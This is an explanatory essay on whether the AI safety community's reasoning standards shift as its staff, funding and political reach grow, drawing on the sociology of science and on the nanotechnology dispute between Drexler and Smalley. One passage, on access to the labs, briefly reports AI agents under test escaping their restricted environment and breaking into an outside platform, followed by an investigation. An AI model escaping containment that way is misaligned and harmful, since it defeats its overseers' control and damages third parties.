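# How the AI safety community's standards of reasoning change as it grows and gains power

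## What is the AI safety community, and how has it grown?

The AI safety community consists of the people and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their worries include AI systems escaping human control and small groups using AI to seize power. The community began in the early 2000s with a few philosophers and self-taught writers, who did much of their arguing online. By late 2026 it had members working at the companies that build the most capable models, a donor on course to commit more than a billion dollars in a year, and political committees active in American elections. Its members have prided themselves on careful reasoning from the start. Governments and companies now act on some of the community's conclusions, so it matters whether growth and influence have changed how its members reason.

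### Who belongs to it

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to two writers, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a philosopher who opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, argued that building a machine far more intelligent than people could turn out very well or catastrophically, so research on the problem should start before anyone could build one. Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dates from 2000, came to argue that any such machine built with current methods would escape control and lead to human extinction.

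Yudkowsky's essays drew readers to LessWrong, the forum around which the rationalist community formed. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, took up AI safety and brought money and recruits. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated several of the old worries as tasks for machine learning researchers. One was "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Of the two founding institutes, Bostrom's closed in April 2024, and MIRI turned that year from technical research to communications and policy.

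The community still includes the forums and effective altruist groups, but it now also includes several other kinds of organization. Universities host research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, employ safety teams. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities. Britain has an AI Security Institute, and the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI lobby governments and recruit members of the public.

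Nobody speaks for all of these people, and they disagree about a good deal. PauseAI wants companies to stop building more powerful models, while safety staff at the labs try to make the next one safe enough to release. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, acknowledges in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that some people think the field has done more harm than good, for instance by advertising how profitable AI could be. The campaigners also have allies well outside the forums. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the names of PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute alongside those of a teachers' union, an actors' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

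AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as biased decisions about loans or policing, is largely a separate research community. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within a single community. But they sorted papers by keyword and then with a language model, and the communities are less separate than that figure suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both.

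### What the early members expected of each other

An epistemic norm is a shared expectation about how people should make, support, challenge or withdraw claims. Yudkowsky set out a code of such norms in an essay on twelve virtues, each of which LessWrong Wiki's *Virtues of rationality* summarises in a line. Under "lightness", a reasoner should be quick to follow the evidence. Under "argument", nobody should let another person's argument go unchallenged. Yudkowsky added that someone who accepts a good argument is receiving a favour, not granting one, and that fairness does not require a position halfway between two sides. A reader who took this seriously had to be willing to reach unpopular conclusions, such as the claim in the 2000s that machines might exterminate humanity.

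Giving probabilities became a habit too. In January 2023 Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, raised his estimate from 300 to 400 people working directly on existential risk from AI. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) gives a 90% confidence interval, a range that he thought had a nine in ten chance of containing the true figure. A related habit is to say in advance what would change one's mind. *Field Building*, a web template for notes on the AI safety field, has a blank percentage beside each claim and a heading for "What would update me".

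Norms need sanctions, meaning rewards or penalties, to enforce them. Most sanctions on the forums are small: praise, silence, or a critical comment. The LessWrong post *PSA* originally said that almost nobody was working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One commenter replied that a few hundred people were doing so and called the post a significant overstatement. Nobody lost a job over the post, but its two authors narrowed the title to work on "superintelligent" systems and added a note admitting that the first version had been "unnecessarily provocative".

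Heavier sanctions need money or authority. A forum commenter in 2010 could be just as offended by someone's statements as a funder could, but had no grant to withdraw. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a grant recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth, after finding public statements of his "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

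Members professed these norms, but that is weak evidence that they followed them, since many communities that praise open criticism punish it when it comes. The norms do provide a standard, set by the members themselves, for judging what they did later.

### How many people

Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed headcount, measured in full-time equivalents. He estimated that 300 people worked in technical research in 2022 and 100 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. For 2025 he estimated about 600 and 500, or 1,100 in all. For the 2025 estimate, he searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then read their staff pages and publications and guessed how many people at each worked on safety.

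Readers who knew the organisations found both overcounts and undercounts. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while McAleese had listed 10. Another, from a Cambridge centre he had listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them should be counted. His spreadsheet listed one group twice and missed many Chinese institutes, as well as academics who work on safety full time but don't belong to an organisation that uses the word. One reader noticed that McAleese had consistently revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher than his latest figure.

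So some of the increase from 400 to 1,100 comes from better counting. The doubling in technical work over three years looks plausible, since it amounts to about 26% a year, not far above the 21% that McAleese fits to the whole period since 2010. The fivefold rise in non-technical work is harder to interpret. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which opened in 2024, and it is debatable whether enforcing an AI law as a civil servant makes someone part of the AI safety community.

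Other figures also show growth but don't settle the field's size. 80,000 Hours estimates that it had a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. According to the same guide, nearly 1,000 former students of one training organisation, BlueDot Impact, now work full-time in AI safety. Unless BlueDot taught almost everyone in the field, either McAleese's total is too low or 80,000 Hours defines a safety role more loosely. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours refers to "a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI. Lab employees make up a modest part of any of these totals. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

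Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train and house newcomers, expect about 2,000 people to go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026 and about 300 to go through other fellowships, according to 80,000 Hours. That is roughly twice McAleese's count of the entire field in 2025. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and less selective programmes probably keep fewer. Even if only 40% of the 2026 fellows stayed, people with a year or less of experience would make up a large share of the field.

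Safety research has spread faster than the community. At the three main machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 (8.3%) at the first two held in 2026. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with available full text. Much of this work comes from researchers who may never have read LessWrong and are not bound by its norms.

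### How much money

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments run for several years, so grantees will spend part of the 2026 money later.

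Manifund, a platform for public grantmaking, keeps a table of the main funders, last updated on 1 November 2026. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
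| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |
| Sum | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The sums are rough. The table counts some dollars twice because one funder gives to another, and its 2026 column mixes targets with money already granted. Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because Manifund adds up two public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate; by November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it had been finalising in June. The table also leaves out government budgets and the labs' spending on their own safety teams.

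Even with a generous discount for all that, funding roughly tripled in a year, far faster than any estimate of staff growth. It also became a little less concentrated among donors. The field relied heavily on Coefficient after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and the field lost another large donor. Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 total, but its share of the 2026 total is about 54%. The second-largest donor on the list, though, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

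### Growth and power

The community grows when it adds people, trainees and papers. It gains power when it gains control over things that other people need or have to obey: money, jobs, AI models, laws and public attention. Growth and power often rise together, but one can increase without much of the other. Two thousand new fellows add a great deal to the size of the field, but most of them control only their own work. The funders in Manifund's table employ the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff on AI safety, many of them in support roles, and this small group decides where nearly $2 billion goes.

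Funders also decide quickly. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, twelve days after his first conversation with the funder. Speed is useful if AI is moving fast. But when two people's approval can create an institute, anyone hoping to found the next one has a reason to want their good opinion.

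Access to the labs is a second sign of power. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. TNW reported in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and that Redwood's money came largely from Coefficient. Neither organisation existed before 2021, and their access depended on OpenAI's invitation.

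A third sign of growth comes from politics. By October 2026, committees that back AI safety candidates had become a major funding force in the American midterm elections, as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

Some of the AI safety community's power may soon depend on the success of the AI companies it scrutinizes. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to TNW. That projection assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold some $370 billion for giving and donate a tenth of it each year. Only part of that would go to AI safety. If share prices fell, funding for scrutiny of AI companies would fall too. Some funders limit their financial ties to these companies.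 According to Manifund, Coefficient by default gives away its stakes in the AI companies it invests in, so that it does not profit from the policies it pays people to promote. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, which would exclude it from most of the new funding.

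## Why do a field's standards change when it grows?

When a community's funding rises and falls with AI companies' share prices, the people who depend on that funding have a motive to judge those companies less strictly. This motive doesn't prove that anyone's standards have changed. Since the 1940s, sociologists have studied how researchers' standards relate to their interests, mostly in the natural sciences, and their work shows what better proof would look like.

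### What scientists profess and what they do

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described four norms that he thought scientists felt bound by. "Universalism" requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Under "communism", meaning common ownership, a discovery belongs to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the credit, so keeping it secret breaks the norm. "Organised scepticism" requires scientists to suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence, even on matters that a church or a government treats as settled. Merton thought scientists followed the fourth norm, "disinterestedness", because rival experts checked each other's results so closely that honesty was usually in a scientist's own interest. He saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest by nature than other people.

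Nobody had written these norms down as a code, so Merton inferred them from scientists' habits, their essays on the scientific spirit and their indignation when someone broke the rules. During the First World War, German, French and English scientists accused each other of nationalist bias and incompetence. Merton pointed out that an accusation of nationalist bias counts as criticism only if people agree that science should be free of it. A norm can therefore survive being broken, and a better sign that it has gone is that people stop objecting to breaches.

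Merton also expected the norms to weaken if laypeople became scientists' main audience. Scientists mostly answer to other scientists, who can check their work, whereas doctors and lawyers serve clients who can't. If colleagues no longer decided who succeeds, he argued, scientists would gain incentives to evade the norms. He offered little evidence for this, but the prediction applies to any research community that turns to persuading ministers and voters.

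Between 1969 and 1972, Ian Mitroff, a business school researcher, interviewed more than 40 scientists who studied the Moon for the Apollo programme. He spoke to each of them four times, in the gaps between missions. His paper *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* reports that almost all of them laughed at the idea of an unbiased observer. Several defended bias. One argued that without it, some sides of an argument would never be heard. Another said that nobody listens to neutral statements, so the statements scientists make in public "are actually stronger than you believe in".

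Mitroff also asked which colleagues were least likely to give up a favourite theory, and three names came up repeatedly. The other scientists rated these three as biased and rigid, but also as unusually creative. Over three years of new evidence from the Moon, they saw almost no change in the three men's positions.

Mitroff drew up a set of "counter-norms" from the interviews and published them in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974). The pairs below follow the extracts that Gilmore (2023) prepared for students in *Scientific norms and counter-norms*. The last pair starts with a norm that another sociologist added to Merton's.

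| Norm | Counter-norm |
|---|---|
| Universalism: it doesn't matter who makes a claim | Particularism: it matters a great deal who makes it |
| Communism: share findings openly | Solitariness: keep control of one's discoveries, in secret if necessary |
| Disinterestedness: serve the whole scientific community | Interestedness: serve one's own circle of colleagues |
| Emotional neutrality | Emotional commitment |

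Mitroff suggested that removing commitment, and even bias, from science might remove one of the main forces that keep research going, but his interviews can't establish that. He compared the three committed men with two less speculative colleagues using other scientists' ratings, which do not show how much commitment contributed to anyone's research. He also acknowledged that many of the reasons he heard might be rationalisations. One interviewee considered lunar science untypical because theorists dominated the field and nobody had been able to experiment on the Moon until two years before. The interviews do support the narrower conclusion that the norms scientists profess do not describe what they do.

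Later surveys provide similar evidence. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* cites a large study by Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, in which scientists with US government health funding thought their typical colleague followed the counter-norms more than Merton's norms. But people can misjudge their colleagues. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* found that scholars underestimated how many others in their discipline had posted data or code online. Disinterestedness has limited support even as an ideal. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, a small majority of researchers said that scientists should change their research interests to get funding.

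To show a decline in the AI safety community, one has to compare what members do now with what members did in 2010. Records are better evidence for this than veterans' memories of a more honest past. Showing that the community of 2026 falls short of Yudkowsky's twelve virtues would prove little, because the community of 2010 probably fell short too.

### Drawing the line around science

Scientists also use their norms as arguments, especially in front of people who control money or jobs. Philosophers had long looked for a test that separates science from everything else, such as Karl Popper's falsifiability, which holds that a theory is not scientific if no observation could refute it. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead asked how scientists themselves draw the line and what they gain by it. He used the term boundary-work for the way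 scientists present certain features of their methods, values or organisation as the essence of science, so that some rival activity falls outside.

His main example is John Tyndall, who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and lectured there to the public. British scientists had few jobs and poor facilities, and Tyndall saw two obstacles to improving both. One was the church, which had great influence over education and over public opinion about nature. When cattle plague struck in 1865 and cholera in 1866, the government called national days of prayer, among other measures. Tyndall supported a proposal to test prayer by having the nation pray for one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused a furious debate.

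The other obstacle was the prestige of engineers. Many Britons believed that self-taught craftsmen had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without help from scientists. If they were right, there was little reason to fund research. Tyndall also competed with engineers directly. He advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses from 1866 and resigned in protest in 1882, after the Board preferred the engineers' advice to his.

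Tyndall described science differently to deal with each obstacle. When he contrasted science with religion, he stressed that it was useful and stuck to observable facts. When he contrasted it with engineering, he stressed that it went beyond the facts to theory, and that it needed no practical use to justify it, any more than Homer's *Iliad* did. The second description had financial advantages. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that if research led to profitable inventions, industrialists could pay for it. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the political elite, were also more likely to want science as a training for the mind than as a way to make money.

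By 1914 civil science received £2 million of public money, or 3.6% of civil spending. Gieryn thinks Tyndall's campaign helped. That is plausible, but Tyndall had died twenty years earlier, and Gieryn does not compare the campaign with other possible causes.

In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, phrenologists and their rivals, the city's anatomists and their allies, all called themselves scientists. Phrenologists believed that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that a large organ means a strong faculty. They claimed to read character from the bumps on a person's skull. Their leading local advocate, George Combe, was popular with the public. His opponents accused him of having religious and political aims, keeping his theory too vague to test, and appealing to popular opinion rather than to experts.

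Combe held that the cerebellum controlled sexual desire and was larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, so Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant. He told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, and compared his treatment by the experts with Galileo's. The experts won. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas about the brain but did not accept Combe as one of them.

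Gieryn's last case is from 1982, when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American science. In August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended leaving nearly all scientific communication free. It distinguished basic research, done in universities for the sake of knowledge, from the technology that others developed from it, and blamed the leaks to the Soviet Union on espionage, equipment sales and illegal trade. The panel used this distinction to resist controls but blurred it elsewhere in the report, where it argued that America's technological lead depended on basic research and hinted that the government should fund more of it.

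Gieryn derives three uses of boundary-work from these cases. Tyndall tried to expand scientists' authority into areas that clergymen and engineers claimed. The anatomists excluded rivals, as the chemist Richard Smalley later tried to do in his dispute with Eric Drexler over what nanotechnology could build. The Academy's panel defended scientists' autonomy by placing the blame for harmful uses outside science. A community could attempt all three at once, and is more likely to as it gains authority, jobs and independence worth protecting.

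People who gain from drawing a boundary can still be right about where it belongs. The anatomists protected their own posts and standing when they shut Combe out, but they were also right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. Combe had interests too, since he wanted scientific backing for his prison reforms, so Hamilton's measurements would have helped an observer decide who was right, but knowing who stood to gain would not. Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall or the panel of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical, and each chose the true description that suited the occasion. Similarly, if an AI safety funder benefits from calling a critic unserious, that is a reason to check the criticism independently, but the criticism may still be wrong.

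### How new ideas win posts and money

A group has to win a position before it can use boundary-work to defend it. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treated a new school of thought as something like a political movement, with people organising to pursue a research programme that others in their field resist. They proposed that such a movement is more likely to start when high-status researchers are unhappy with the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to jobs, funding and prestige, and if it has places such as laboratories, conferences and retreats where members can meet possible recruits. Members also need to present their ideas in a way that connects with what people in the field already care about, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did for machine learning researchers.

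In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview on MIRI's website, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Frickel who might use research on such movements. Frickel first suggested academics who want to change the direction of their field. He said it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, good ideas are necessary, but the ones that succeed have advocates who build alliances and organise support.

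Frickel and Gross set out to explain why movements succeed, rather than how success changes their standards. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that they mostly list favourable conditions and give little detail on how those conditions lead to success. Their theory therefore does not explain how, for example, getting money might make a movement's members less critical of each other.

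### Three routes from growth to new norms

Growth may also change very little. Members of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, used to complain every September about new university students who didn't know the customs. In September 1993, America Online gave all its customers access, and newcomers kept arriving from then on. Many people concluded that sudden growth ruins a community. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea using 45 million comments and ten Reddit communities that administrators had added to the list every new user joined automatically. One of these communities, NotTheOnion, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to more than 3 million in a year.

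Average comment scores, which reflect users' votes, fell by about a third of a point for the first few months, then rose to about a third of a point above their old level. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer. The communities' language did not become more like the rest of Reddit's, though attention concentrated on a smaller share of posts. Newcomers vote too, so the higher scores may partly reflect their tastes rather than the founders' standards. Still, the study is good evidence that growth in numbers alone need not destroy a community's character. It is not evidence about growth that brings salaries and political influence, because Reddit offered its commenters neither.

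When a community's norms change, one possible reason is that different people have joined. Suppose 80 of a community's 100 founders admit their mistakes in public, and 120 of 300 newcomers do the same. The share of members who admit mistakes falls from 80% to 50%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Researchers could detect this by following the same people over time. If the founders still admit mistakes at the old rate and the newcomers have done so less often since they joined, the change in membership explains the fall. If the founders have changed too, either the newcomers have influenced them or there is another cause. Departures can also change norms, since a community becomes more agreeable when its most argumentative members leave.

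Standards may also change because the same people respond to different rewards. *Debunking the Myth of Value-Neutral Virginity* suggests that scientists break norms more often when they expect colleagues to let it pass. Many openly keep exciting results to themselves until publication, for example, but would not admit to leaving unwelcome results unpublished. If rewards cause a change, it should come after a new source of money or jobs appears, and be larger among people who depend on that source than among similar people who don't. The comparison has to include how recipients behaved before they got the money, because the funder may simply have picked people who already agreed with it. Copying can also be mistaken for an effect of rewards. In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so they may end up agreeing without any reward for it.

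When opponents attack a field, its members may stop criticising each other in public or make their claims sound more certain. They may also improve their evidence. Frickel told Muehlhauser that climate scientists had responded to organised denial with more and better data, as well as better organisation. Stricter public standards do not always make claims more accurate. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* cites an argument by Brysse and colleagues that climate scientists' norms of restraint had biased their claims towards caution.

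If opponents cause the change, it should follow an attack, be strongest on the subject under attack, and appear even among members with no grant or job at stake. People should also speak more freely in private than in public. That last sign is weak on its own, because rewards can also make people's public and private statements differ. Mitroff's lunar scientist, for example, overstated his views in public just to get attention.

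To conclude that standards have not changed, a researcher would need to find that the same people, and newcomers like them, behave much as before in comparable situations. The comparison should use rates rather than collected examples, because a forum with ten times as many comments will have about ten times as many bad ones even if its standards have held steady.

Real cases will often mix the routes. Tyndall's opponent, the church, also influenced who could teach science and where, so for him resisting it and pursuing rewards were much the same thing. Lin and colleagues could isolate the effect of newcomers only because outsiders had decided which communities would grow. Ordinarily, whatever makes a community grow may also change its norms directly. AI safety grew as AI became more capable, and better AI could have changed how members argue even if nobody new had joined.

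### Four questions for the historical cases

Nanotechnology, early genetics and effective altruism all grew fast and gained money or political influence. Frickel warned that single case studies produce little general knowledge, and asked for work that compares movements directly. Comparing these three cases can show how growth could damage a field's reasoning and what to look for in AI safety, provided we ask the same questions about each. It can't show how often such damage occurs, particularly because historians remember these cases partly for what went wrong.

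1. **Which standard changed?** The answer should name something that people did, such as publishing failed results or replying to critics. "Rigour declined" is too vague to check.
2. **Who enforced it?** Colleagues, funders, employers and governments have different sanctions. A change that only funders enforced points to rewards, for example, while one that began among new members points to recruitment.
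3. **What did advocacy require?** Merton expected trouble when laypeople became the main audience. Winning them over may require more certainty, simpler claims or a united front, and each puts pressure on a different norm.
4. **What happened to predictions?** A community can become more secretive or less polite and still forecast well. It may even forecast better after expelling its critics, if the critics were as wrong as Combe. The test is to compare what members predicted, and when, with what happened.

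## What happened when nanotechnology won government money?

Before nanotechnology had a large government programme, it had a popular movement that made predictions with specific dates. We can therefore ask which of the field's faults came with the money and which were there already.

### A popular book and a government programme

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the public to nanotechnology in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed "assemblers", microscopic machines that could build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing reactive molecules in exact positions. Drexler thought assemblers would bring enormous wealth, much longer lives and the settlement of space. He also warned that they might copy themselves out of control and consume all life on Earth, leaving only "gray goo". He believed someone would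 build assemblers sooner or later, and he wanted society to prepare.

*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) follows the American field from 1986 to 2005, using 16 interviews, 327 news stories, 262 items from the journal *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and 52 newsletters of the Foresight Institute. Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the institute to spread his ideas. Its first conference, in 1989, was small and by invitation, but its 2001 conference drew more than 500 people. In the early years, most scientists who had heard of assemblers considered them science fiction, and few argued with Drexler in public. When a magazine printed a critique by the journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990), its editors said it was a relief to have any technical challenge at all.

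Meanwhile, physicists and chemists had new microscopes that could show and move single atoms, and they began using Drexler's word for their own work. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for "nanotechnology", which it defined as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Much existing research fitted that definition, and none of it needed assemblers.

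Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, belonged to both groups for a while. He later wrote that reading Drexler's book in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology, and he gave keynote talks at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997. In 1996 he won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow balls of carbon atoms. In June 1999 he told Congress that nanotechnology would revolutionise industry and people's lives.

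His colleagues had a financial reason to want Congress to listen. The federal budget for medical research was on course to double in five years, while money for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology programme was one way to get politicians excited about the physical sciences again. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across several federal agencies. In an early review, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, put spending at about $1 billion since the start of the 2001 fiscal year.

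### A public quarrel and a changed law

Three months after Clinton's announcement, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity, and that researchers should stop working on them. Nanoscientists ignored him at first, but by November 2000 they were fighting back. The biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that the research community had to divorce itself from "the lunatic fringe". In September 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible.

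The fear spread anyway. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of nanomachines that escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of nearly 1.6 million copies, and Prince Charles publicly worried about grey goo. Scientists had recently watched public alarm shut genetically modified crops out of Europe. Smalley thought talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology, according to *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), which introduced four letters between him and Drexler in the 1 December 2003 issue of *Chemical & Engineering News*. He could sincerely believe assemblers were impossible and also see that saying so would protect the programme.

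Two days after the letters appeared, a new law committed the government to several more years of rising nanotechnology budgets. An earlier version of the bill had included a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's later name for building with assemblers, was feasible. The final version limited the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do when they freeze. Chemists were already doing this. The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, reported in early 2004 that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The Alliance's president compared the arguments of one of Drexler's allies to a drunk's hallucinations.

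In both of his letters, Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review. The industry's lobbyists worked to stop such a study, even though it might have proved right the people who called assemblers a fantasy.

### Could assemblers work?

In a chemical reaction, many neighbouring atoms move at once. Smalley thought an assembler, a machine that builds with atoms, would have to control all of them, with a separate "finger" holding each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit into the space around the reaction. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and might not let go in the right place.

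Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot. The molecule's atoms are already bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. Living cells put molecules together without fingers, using enzymes, which are proteins that speed up reactions, and ribosomes, which build proteins. Drexler's reply answers the original form of the objection well.

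Smalley then asked what an assembler would have in place of fingers. If it used enzymes, it would need water, and it could make the kinds of things living bodies make, but not steel or a silicon crystal. If it did not use enzymes, Drexler had to explain a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler chose the second option and described a desktop factory with computers, conveyors and positioning arms, but no enzymes or roaming robots. The arms would prevent most unwanted reactions by controlling where molecules met. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or make something else.

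Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. Two molecules pushed together will usually react in the wrong way, he wrote, because the right reaction requires many atoms to move together along a particular path. An enzyme guides those atoms by surrounding them with a carefully shaped group of other atoms. He had seen no convincing evidence that a robot arm could reliably carry out more than a very few reactions.

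This changes the question from whether assemblers are possible to how many useful reactions a machine can perform by positioning alone, which neither man answered. Drexler pointed to calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which he said had survived a decade of scrutiny. He sketched a route in stages, from molecules that assemble themselves to machines with more and more control, but had no experiment showing that an assembler would work. Smalley never showed that there had to be few such reactions. He made the invalid argument that Drexler, by providing no working strategy, had implicitly agreed that the idea could not work, and then accused him of scaring children.

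Richard Jones, a British physicist, later raised a different objection. Cells contain molecular machines, but physics in water at that scale is so unlike everyday physics that these machines work on different principles from gears and conveyors. They are therefore weaker evidence that Drexler's factory could work than they seem.

The magazine had framed the exchange as a case for and against assemblers. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, examined how the exchange came about and how people later described it. They use the term "para-scientific media" for publications that have close ties to scientific journals but also address other kinds of expert. They say people at these publications recruited Drexler and Smalley into a contest between two extremes, although there were many uncertainties and they did not divide neatly in two. Kaplan and Radin also credit these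 publications with influencing policy, but this exchange came too late to affect the 2003 law, which the House had debated on 20 November. The journalists were also only partly to blame for the polarisation, since Smalley had been calling assemblers impossible for two years and Drexler had posted his opening letter online before the magazine printed it.

The review that Congress had ordered, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), quickly confirmed that self-assembly was feasible. The committee then chose to examine molecular manufacturing as well, so the change in the law's wording had not kept the subject out.

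Some of the committee's evidence counted against Smalley. One research group had carried out every step of a simple organic reaction with the tip of a scanning microscope, and another had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. The committee also noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in plants does not work in a watery environment, so Smalley was too strict in allowing only water or an unknown chemistry.

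But these experiments were slow and very difficult, and Drexler's factory would have to be extremely fast and accurate. If a machine made one mistake in every million steps, an object with a trillion parts would contain about a million faults unless something corrected them. The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that the tools he needed did not exist and nobody could yet predict their speed, error rate or range of reactions. It favoured funding experiments that could link the theory to something researchers could build. Its conclusion did not support Smalley's claim of impossibility or Drexler's confidence.

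Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis around New Year 2010 that no federal money had yet gone to those experiments. Jones replied that chemistry with scanning microscopes had proved harder and less useful than expected, and that Drexler himself now saw machines made of DNA as the way forward. In 2016 Fraser Stoddart, who had spoken at Foresight's 1995 conference, shared a Nobel Prize for molecules whose parts move in a controlled way. These molecules are a long way from an assembler, which nobody has built.

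### Did the scientists take over Drexler's field?

Drexler's supporters describe what happened as theft, an account that Jones sets out and rejects in Soft Machines' *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*. In this account, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined a radical new technology in a 1959 lecture, Drexler developed and named it, and the government paid for it. Chemists and materials scientists then took the money, spent it on things like stain-resistant trousers, and ridiculed Drexler. Drexler (2004) gives a milder account in *Nanotechnology*, saying that a broad definition let specialists attach Feynman's prestige to unrelated research.

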